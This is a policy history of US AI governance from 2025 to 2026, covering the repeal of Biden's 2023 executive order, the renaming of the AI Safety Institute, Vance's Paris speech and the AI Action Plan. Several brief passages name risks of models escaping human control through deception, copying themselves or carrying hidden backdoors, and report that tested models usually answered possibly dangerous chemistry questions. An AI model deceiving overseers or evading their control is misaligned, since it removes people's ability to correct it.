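In September 2026 Basu called Sacks a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* described him as Trump's top adviser on AI. Sacks's friends also had access to Trump. That month Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at *All-In*'s annual conference and took the call in front of the audience. In response to talk of the podcast's influence, White House spokesman Kush Desai said that Trump listened to a variety of experts and that his open communication with technology leaders had widened America's lead.

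Trump had by then decided to appoint a new AI czar. Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host, was among the rumored candidates, but Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Clayton also took charge of a new AI task force, though reports differed on who would lead it with him. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, while *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) included an interview with Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, as co-chair. Kupor had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz for years. Accelerationists therefore lost the post that Sacks had made important but still had an ally near the top of the new structure.

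The accelerationists also had to argue with people who outranked them. Curi describes several competing factions and places Sacks in one with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who shared his suspicion that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. The Commerce Department had already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

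Outside government, Sacks campaigned against AI companies' calls for a coordinated slowdown, which he warned would lead to regulatory capture, and he repeatedly attacked Anthropic online. Hashim (2026) found in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action were senior executives at Craft. Craft said that it was not a donor and that its employees could sit on non-profit boards in a personal capacity. By early November, Hashim had found no sign of the $100 million. The group had set up a political action committee but dissolved it before it raised or spent any money.

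## How the 2023 executive order was revoked and what replaced it

Trump revoked the 2023 order within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed a replacement that assigned David Sacks and two other officials to review the work agencies had done under the revoked order. He didn't need a vote in Congress for either step, because Congress had never written the 2023 order's requirements into law.

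### What the order required of companies

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) consists mostly of instructions from President Biden to his own departments. He told them to write guidelines, study risks and recruit specialists, on subjects from biological weapons to discrimination in hiring. Only a few provisions applied to private companies. The most important was section 4.2, in which he told the commerce secretary to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

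Developers had to describe any large training run, current or planned, and how they protected it against intruders. They also had to state who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model responds) and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on such tests, developers had to report any they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real events or a model's ability to copy itself.

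The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The examples in Biden's definition were models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. The last of these, loss of control, had worried the AI safety movement for two decades.

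Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the order also set a provisional threshold in computing power. Companies had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report that too. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The commerce secretary could revise these figures as the technology changed.

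The duty was only to report. A company did not need a licence to train a model, and if its tests went badly, it had to tell the government but could still release the model.

Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information on whether American industry can supply the national defence. The Commerce Department argued that makers of missile launchers, radar and security software were already building AI into their products. It said officials therefore needed to know whether the best models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy might do with them.

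### Where the work stood in January 2025

Commerce sent the companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline. In September it proposed turning this one-time survey into permanent quarterly reporting, in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). Anyone who planned to train a model above the threshold or acquire a large cluster in the next six months would have to email the department, then answer its questions within 30 days. After that, the company would have to notify the department every quarter until it had gone seven quarters in a row with nothing to report. The department would keep the answers confidential.

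Comments on the proposed rule closed in October. In mid-November, AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI policy, still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Biden left office without completing it.

Agencies had made much more progress on their other assignments. On the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) listed more than a hundred actions, all completed on schedule. The White House was assessing its own work, and the count gave a published study the same weight as a new safeguard. But revocation could not undo much of this work. NIST had already published its guides to managing the risks of generative AI, and companies could keep using them under any president.

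### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked the AI order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". It cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). The AI order is 59th on the list, between one on vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

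Those complaints fit the 2023 order's extensive material on equity and civil rights, but have nothing to do with training runs or red-team tests. Trump also left in force an order Biden had signed six days earlier to get AI data centres built on federal land, and replaced it only in July. Trump's first-day actions therefore show general hostility to Biden's programme more clearly than any worked-out accelerationist policy.

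The replacement policy came on 23 January in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order is less than two pages long, and one sentence makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Biden's order had listed eight principles, the first of which was that AI must be safe and secure. Trump's order uses the word "safe" only when it cites the title of the revoked order.

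Trump assigned the review of earlier actions to Michael Kratsios, the assistant to the president for science and technology; Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser. They were to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify actions that conflicted with or hindered the new policy. The agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Where that took time, they were to grant companies every available exemption in the meantime. The three officials also had 180 days, until 22 July, to produce what became the AI Action Plan.

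The choice of reviewers helped accelerationists. On 20 January Trump had assigned the follow-up on nearly all the revoked orders to the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils, who had dozens of other subjects to handle. Three days later he assigned the AI review to people who worked on technology, including Sacks, an investor who thought regulation was the main danger. "Dominance" is also a loose enough test to give reviewers plenty of discretion. Sacks was less responsible for the revocation itself, which Trump had promised before Sacks began raising money for him.

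### The reporting duty ended and the legal power remained

Revocation cancelled the instruction requiring the commerce secretary to collect reports. The draft rule had not taken effect, so Trump's officials had no rule to repeal. If Commerce had finished it in time, the new administration would normally have had to publish a proposal to withdraw it, take comments and give reasons that would stand up in court. Congress could also have struck down a rule that recent by simple majorities. Either route would have been slower and more public than revoking the order, which was item 59 on a list.

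Revoking Biden's order did not end the Commerce Department's power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act, because that power came through Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012. Trump kept that order, though the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) revised it in September 2026 to change how departments settle disputes over energy. A commerce secretary could probably survey AI developers again without asking Congress.

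A lesser-known part of section 4.2 told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Biden based this on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015. Because Biden's 2023 order had amended Obama's declaration, Trump had to notify Congress when he revoked the order. In his letter of 17 March, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he confirmed that the emergency remained in effect.

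### Rules for the government's own AI

Biden's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued two memoranda in 2024 on federal agencies' use of AI. One told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI and apply minimum safeguards to any uses that affected people's rights or safety. The other covered AI purchasing. Instead of revoking the memoranda, Trump gave OMB 60 days in Executive Order 14179 to revise both "as necessary".

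OMB replaced them on 3 April 2025, ten days late. In the new versions, it pressed agencies to adopt AI faster and with less paperwork, but it kept much more of the old policy than the rhetoric of January had suggested. The chief AI officers and the lists remained. OMB merged the old categories of risky use into one, "high-impact" AI, for which it still required testing before deployment, an assessment of likely effects and human oversight.

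Part of the explanation is that Congress had required this guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed at the end of his first term. OMB could rewrite its guidance on agencies' use of AI, but it couldn't stop issuing any. No such law required the reports on frontier models, and they ended at once. The comparison is imperfect because industry cared far more about the reports than about how a federal agency screens benefit claims, and the administration had its own interest in AI that worked.

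### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Revoking the 2023 order did not close the AI Safety Institute, because the order had never named it. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside NIST within days of the order. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place, and in February 2025 it announced a research partnership with Scale AI, Kratsios's former employer.

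On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The charge was odd because the institute had no power to regulate anyone.

The tasks listed next were much less dramatic. CAISI would stay within NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks. It would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, a role Biden had given the institute in almost the same words in an October 2024 national security memorandum.

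Other tasks did change the mission. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The wording allows for other dangers, but Lutnick did not mention models that copy themselves or evade human control, both of which Biden's order had named. CAISI would also examine rival countries' systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and track how American AI compared. Abroad, it would "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Advocating for an industry is an awkward role for an agency that also tests that industry's products.

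People who wanted more oversight disagreed about how bad the change was. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and credited bipartisan support, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, thought the new name marked a shift from public accountability and reducing long-term risks to speed and global competition.

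The testing work supports the first view, since it is the kind of work the old AI Safety Institute was set up to do. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark from the February 2025 partnership. It has 600 questions on chemistry, a subject the government chose, and the answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, the best of which answered roughly 67 per cent of the questions correctly. Even when a model identified a question as one that might be dangerous, it usually answered.

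Carvao's view seems stronger on the body's standing. By then it had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump had told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart got. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. These details come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Two former officials also told the AP about a recent request that staff report informally to a White House office.

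Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House, under Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help run the center. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the center prominence and money. Critics feared that the White House would soften the center's findings to please the industry. Both outcomes are possible because no statute fixed the center's budget, its leadership or its duty to publish. For the same reason, it remained weak and vulnerable even after the administration had taken up pre-release review in 2026.

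### What the repeal was worth

The administration justified Executive Order 14179 by arguing that Biden's order had put unnecessary burdens on companies and threatened American leadership. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, objected more specifically that Biden had based his testing and reporting rules on a Cold War law about national defence, even though much wider worries about discrimination and lost jobs had driven the order.

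"Burdensome" is hard to defend as a description of what companies had to do in January 2025. Commerce estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large and rich. It estimated that the paperwork under the proposed rule would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Even at $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year, shared among firms that were spending billions on data centres. The department had a motive to keep its estimate low, and the figure leaves out the cost of running the tests. But the true cost would have to be at least a hundred times higher to plausibly have slowed any of them down.

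AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies the 2023 order as applying mainly to the government, not to the private sector. That seems right, because when Commerce drafted its rule, all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26.

The critics had a stronger case about where the order was heading. Commerce expected the number of companies covered to grow, and it would soon have done so had the order stayed in force. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took several times 10^26 operations to train. Biden had also told officials to work towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered* (2024)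 described the order as one of the government's most comprehensive efforts on AI, and a programme that broad could well have produced binding rules in a second Democratic term. Accelerationists therefore had reason to want it revoked before agencies had finished building on it.

For the AI safety movement, the main loss was information. Under the 2023 order, officials could demand test results from any developer above the threshold. Afterwards they depended on what companies chose to share, and at the time of the revocation only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to their models. Those agreements were better than the compulsory reports in one respect, because they let government staff test a model themselves instead of reading the company's account, but they did not cover developers that chose not to sign.

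The repeal saved companies very little money and ended a system that had barely started to work. Its main benefit to accelerationists was removing a basis for later rules. But a later president could revoke Executive Order 14179 with one signature and, if the Defense Production Act were still in force, send out the survey again.

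## Vance's Paris speech and the public case against AI safety

Three weeks after Trump revoked the 2023 order, Vice President JD Vance told foreign governments about the new American attitude to AI. He spoke for fifteen minutes on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the safety summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. With heads of state in the audience, he could lend legitimacy to one side of the debate over AI safety.

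### Four points and a contrast

Vance made four points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and America the partner other countries chose. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would not let American AI become a tool of authoritarian censorship. Finally, he said the administration would keep to a "pro-worker growth path".

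Vance's opening lines drew more attention. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Later he said countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance discussed none of the dangers Biden's order had named. The threats he described came from people: authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda, large companies that might censor their users, and regulators. Near the end he compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for liberty in the right ones. The comparison leaves out the AI safety movement's most distinctive worry, that well-intentioned developers might lose control of what they build.

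Some of Vance's vocabulary came from the accelerationist side. He promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech", and Andreessen Horowitz had used "little tech" as a lobbying slogan since 2024. But much of the speech was an ordinary defence of American exporters that a Republican administration with no interest in accelerationism might also have made. Vance complained about Europe's laws on online content and data protection, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

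### Do incumbents want safety rules to protect themselves?

Vance said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He had made much the same point as a senator in July 2024.

Put that way, it is only advice to be suspicious, and hardly anyone would disagree. Accelerationists use the argument to reject the rules altogether, which takes four premises:

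1. The companies that lead the market are the main people asking for safety rules.
2. The rules would burden smaller rivals more than the leaders.
3. The leaders ask for the rules because of that advantage.
4. Rules that companies want for this reason do the public more harm than good.

Market leaders have asked for rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. But the next year OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's bill. At the Paris summit, Altman told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. By then the largest companies were mostly on Vance's side, while some of the best-known calls for rules came from scientists such as Bengio and Hinton, who were not selling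 models.

Whether safety rules burden smaller companies more than large ones depends on how legislators write them. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a $2 million audit programme that is negligible for a company with billions in revenue could bankrupt a startup. Vance's example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, supports his argument because it covers firms of almost every size, and he said that some small ones had blocked European users. Licences like those Altman suggested could be even harder on newcomers, who would have to satisfy officials before they earned anything and would probably be held to standards modelled on what the leading companies already did.

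The AI safety movement's main American proposals, California's bill and Biden's order, set thresholds that only large companies were likely to exceed. A startup below the threshold would have gained a slight advantage over the leaders. Accelerationists can reply that thresholds become outdated, because training runs grow until ordinary companies exceed limits meant for the largest ones. That is a good reason to let officials raise the threshold, as Biden's order did. The EU's AI Act covers even small firms that make hiring software, but its heaviest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 training operations.

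Motives are harder to check than costs, but a company that wants rules to keep newcomers out should lose interest once legislators exempt the newcomers. Anthropic tepidly supported a version of the California bill that exempted nearly every startup, which is evidence against that motive in this case. The evidence is not conclusive, because a laboratory that already spends heavily on safety also gains if the law makes equally large rivals spend as much.

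The weakest premise in Vance's argument is that a rule must be bad if the companies asking for it would benefit. Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that both favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the first for profit and the second for conscience. The fact that bootleggers profited doesn't show whether the bans were wise. To judge an AI rule, officials need to know how dangerous the models are and whether the rule would help, and Vance discussed neither. He was also suspicious only of companies that ask for rules, although those that lobby against them have money at stake too, including very large incumbents such as Meta and Google.

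The argument is therefore strong against licensing and against duties that apply to every developer, but weak against a reporting rule that covers only a few very large companies, like the one Trump had just revoked.

### Passages that accelerationists would not have written

Vance promised American workers "a seat at the table" in all the federal government's major policy decisions. He said AI would never replace human beings and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers missed the point. Someone who wants companies to deploy AI as fast as possible has no obvious reason to give workers a say in it. Vance also tied the promise to a "worker first approach to immigration". Many of the technology investors around Trump disliked that approach because they wanted to hire skilled foreigners.

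He did not explain how workers would get their seat. Besides its main declaration, the summit produced a statement on labour that called for protecting workers' rights and sharing the gains from AI fairly. The United States also declined to sign it, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Vance mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, a complaint that plenty of accelerationists shared. He also promised that the administration would "ensure" that American systems were free from ideological bias. To do that, a government has to decide what counts as bias and put some pressure on developers to remove it, so the promise was strange coming from someone who had just warned against excessive regulation.

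He also promised to close off adversaries' routes to powerful AI. That suited the China hawks better than it suited Sacks.

Vance devoted one of the speech's 95 sentences to safety itself, saying near the end that concerns about it did not all "go out the window" but that "focus matters". He gave no example of a concern worth keeping, but the sentence left him free to take up particular risks later without contradicting himself.

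### Why America and Britain refused to sign

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The United States and Britain did not sign. The signatories pledged to widen access to AI, limit its environmental impact and make it safe and trustworthy, but made few concrete commitments.

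Law Gazette reported that the American government declined to give its reasons. CSIS relayed reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report from the summit's first day that the United States had insisted the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Vance spoke on the second day, so the American objections came before his speech.

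Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", as quoted in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied following Washington, and Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* quotes the prime minister's spokesperson as "not aware of the US reasons or position".

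Not everyone believed the government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* described the refusal more generously, as a possible sign that Britain was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. The explanation is at least consistent with the government's continued funding of AI safety research, though the government was also trying to stay on good terms with Trump while he imposed tariffs on steel.

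Neither refusal hurt the AI safety movement much, because the declaration offered it little. The Future of Life Institute had itself urged countries not to sign, calling the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### What was already under way

France had moved the summits away from safety long before Vance arrived. It replaced "safety" with "action" in the title, invited more than a thousand people instead of Bletchley's hundred or so, and used the event to announce €109 billion of investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards, while companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around the city. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to cut red tape, though Vance did not stay for her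 speech. President Macron still argued that AI needed rules to move forward, but the headlines understated how much he and Vance agreed.

On 14 February, three days after Vance's Paris speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The change at first looks like a better case for Vance's influence. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, cited the new name as a sign that other nations saw the need to stop treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

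Vance's speech probably did not influence the UK's decision three days later to replace "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name along with a new team on criminal misuse, a partnership with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic, and officials could hardly have arranged all that in three days. The ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) also presented the change as a companion to a growth plan the government had already launched. The new administration in Washington may still have influenced the choice of word, since CSIS noted rumours at the summit that the American institute would drop "safety" too.

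The renaming also changed less than the Chamber implied. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, the sort of worry Vance had left out.

In American policy, too, Vance was describing a change that Trump had already made. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* and called it the end of a one-month correction that began when Trump revoked Biden's order.

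Vance added a set of phrases backed by the White House's authority, and his allies quickly used them. R Street contrasted his optimism with the "anti-innovation interest groups" at earlier summits. Three weeks after the speech, Richards quoted him at length, then asked Congress for a single national strategy "focused on opportunity" in place of the rules that California, Colorado and other states were considering. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many others in the AI safety community had misjudged how fast political priorities were changing. They had expected the Paris organisers to respect the work begun at Bletchley, even with different priorities. But Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, who were critics of the industry, welcomed the declaration's move away from "AI safety" in *Expert Comment*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, although they thought the summit had missed a chance for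 global governance.

### Vance on AI risk after Paris

Vance soon sounded less certain. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not do the same. A year later he told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reports both that remark and one he made to a Christian podcaster in September 2026, that a burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable. He also thought asking AI for marital advice was "kind of satanic". His unease seems real, but it comes more from his religion than from the AI safety movement.

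That month Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and other executives backed him. Vance told reporters on 14 September that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He had made the same argument in Paris. He did not explain what the companies hoped to gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). But he also said the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly", ideally with Congress and the White House in agreement. The same day, Trump called the recent warnings a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026).

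On the *All-In* podcast, Vance then conceded that Amodei, whom accelerationists had accused most strongly of seeking regulatory capture, was not after it. Everybody he knew told him Amodei was earnest, he said, in remarks quoted in the Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). He now objected that developers should not build something dangerous and then ask the government to deal with it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, adding that they should give other companies the tools to defend themselves. The most radical people in the AI safety movement had also been telling the laboratories to stop, though they wanted governments to enforce it.

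At the end of September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Vance dismissed "doomerism" and said that a *Terminator*-style machine takeover was "just not gonna happen". He did see a danger in the frontier models' "remarkable ability" to help hackers. He wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability law before trying any large new regulatory system. In Paris he had mentioned safety rules only as a burden or a trick, but he now accepted that regulations "can actually make us safer" if officials write them carefully, as quoted in IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

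Vance did not move steadily in one direction. A few days later, he compared the push to regulate AI to governments' response to COVID-19, according to the Russian business daily Ведомости (*Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026).

Vance's position changed most on jobs. In Paris, he had expected workers to gain higher wages and better benefits from AI. At the start of December 2026, he warned an audience in Alabama that AI could produce extreme inequality and reduce Americans to something like wage slavery, the Russian news agency РИА Новости reported in *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026).

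## What each camp won in the AI Action Plan

Five days before Vance spoke in Paris, the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan. It published the plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. Accelerationists got most of the policy direction they wanted. The AI safety movement got official support it had sought for years for research and testing, but no requirement that developers test a model, report on it or delay its release.

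### Comments, drafting and access

The public could comment from 6 February to 15 March. Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 submissions a few days after the deadline. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, has 10,068 in its final archive, *Comments Received in Response to*, after officials removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable and several think tanks among the participants.

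The White House (2025) published the comments in April but didn't have to answer them, because they were about a plan rather than a proposed regulation. An agency that proposes a regulation must respond to serious objections or risk losing in court. Reading all the comments was a big job, and IFP, a think tank that works on innovation policy, used AI to extract the recommendations and put them in a searchable database.

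The plan's named authors are Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Dean Ball, a think-tank writer, did much of the drafting. He joined Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in mid-April, a month after comments closed, and told Lawfare that the job he was offered would "heavily involve leading the drafting of the action plan". MeriTalk reported that he announced his departure on 11 August. In the Lawfare interview, he said that carrying out a plan took different skills from drafting one. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he described the document as the product of months of work across the government.

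Ball does not fit neatly into either camp. He had written against California's Senate Bill 1047, but in an October 2024 article he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns of catastrophe, asked laboratories to be more open about their most advanced models. His views may explain some of the plan's safety content as well as any lobbying does.

Companies had easy access to the administration while it prepared the plan. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called it "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Andreessen Horowitz later had at least as much access. When senior White House officials considered moves that might affect technology companies' AI plans, they regularly called the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, before anyone else outside government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s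 Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). That report came out more than six months after the plan, so it is weaker evidence about the drafting.

### Three pillars

The AI Action Plan groups more than ninety recommended actions into three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has the text of the recommendations.

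The innovation pillar begins with deregulation. OSTP would ask businesses which federal rules got in the way of AI, and the budget office (OMB) would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. Officials would review every investigation the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden to check whether it rested on a theory of liability that burdened AI too much. Agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. NIST would delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

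Much of the rest of this pillar has little to do with regulation. The AI Action Plan encourages open models, which anyone can download and modify, but leaves developers to decide whether to release them. It recommends retraining displaced workers, building automated laboratories, improving scientific datasets and exploring the sequencing of genomes of living things on federal land. It also identifies slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a shortage of models, as the main obstacle to AI's benefits. It lists a lack of clear standards for governance and reducing risk among the causes, which is an argument for some of the work that accelerationists tend to think slows AI down.

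Most of the infrastructure pillar concerns permits and electricity. Federal agencies must by law study the environmental effects of projects they approve, and the AI Action Plan proposes excluding many data-centre decisions from detailed study. It also proposes opening federal land to data centres and power plants, stopping existing power stations from closing early, and connecting reliable new sources, including geothermal and nuclear, to the grid as fast as possible. The pillar also covers chip factories, training for electricians, highly secure data centres for the military, and a centre for companies to share information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure.

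Abroad, the government would help American companies sell complete AI systems, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". Diplomats would oppose burdensome rules and Chinese influence in bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD. The international pillar also contains the proposals that mattered most to the AI safety movement, on export controls, biosecurity and dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

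### What had legal force

The AI Action Plan was not binding. It named a lead agency for many of its actions but set no deadlines and allotted no money. Ball told Statecraft that OSTP had no formal power and controlled no budget. For each recommendation to take effect, an agency had to write a rule, change its grant conditions or spend money it already had, and some recommendations would have needed Congress to act.

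On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed three executive orders that gave parts of it more force. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the orders bind federal agencies within the limits of the president's powers.

"Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" replaced Biden's order on building data centres on federal land. It told agencies to speed up approvals for large data centres and the power lines, power plants and chip factories that serve them. A project could qualify if it added more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or its sponsor committed at least $500 million.

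In "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government would support its chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

"Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" required agencies to buy only language models that met the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump left OMB to explain how to check compliance. The order applied to models sold to the government, so a developer could ignore it if it was willing to lose federal customers. It was the only one of the three orders that put pressure on how developers build models, and that pressure came from conservative complaints about bias, not from either camp in the dispute over safety.

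### Four wish lists

Comparing the plan with what people had asked for shows more precisely who gained. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarised the submission from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Lehane (2025) wrote OpenAI's submission, and Anthropic (2025) sent its own. On the safety side, Van Beek (2025) wrote *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter.

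In the table, "adopted" means that the plan contains essentially the same action and "partly" that it contains a weaker or narrower one.

| Submission | Request | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, for Andreessen Horowitz | Have the federal government, not the states, lead in regulating AI models | Partly: pressure on states through federal funds, but no preemption |
| | Enforce existing laws against harmful uses instead of regulating how companies build models | Partly: no new duties on developers, but little about enforcement |
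| | Clarify that copyright law lets developers train models | Absent |
| | Support open-source models | Adopted |
| Anthropic | Keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its testing agreements | Adopted, under the name CAISI |
| | Restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Absent |
| | Set up channels for laboratories and intelligence agencies to share threats | Partly: cooperation on security, but no dedicated channels |
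| | Build 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027 | Partly: faster permits and a better grid, but no target |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Protect companies that volunteer for federal testing from state laws on frontier models | Partly: voluntary testing, but no protection |
| | Defend developers' use of copyrighted material in training | Absent |
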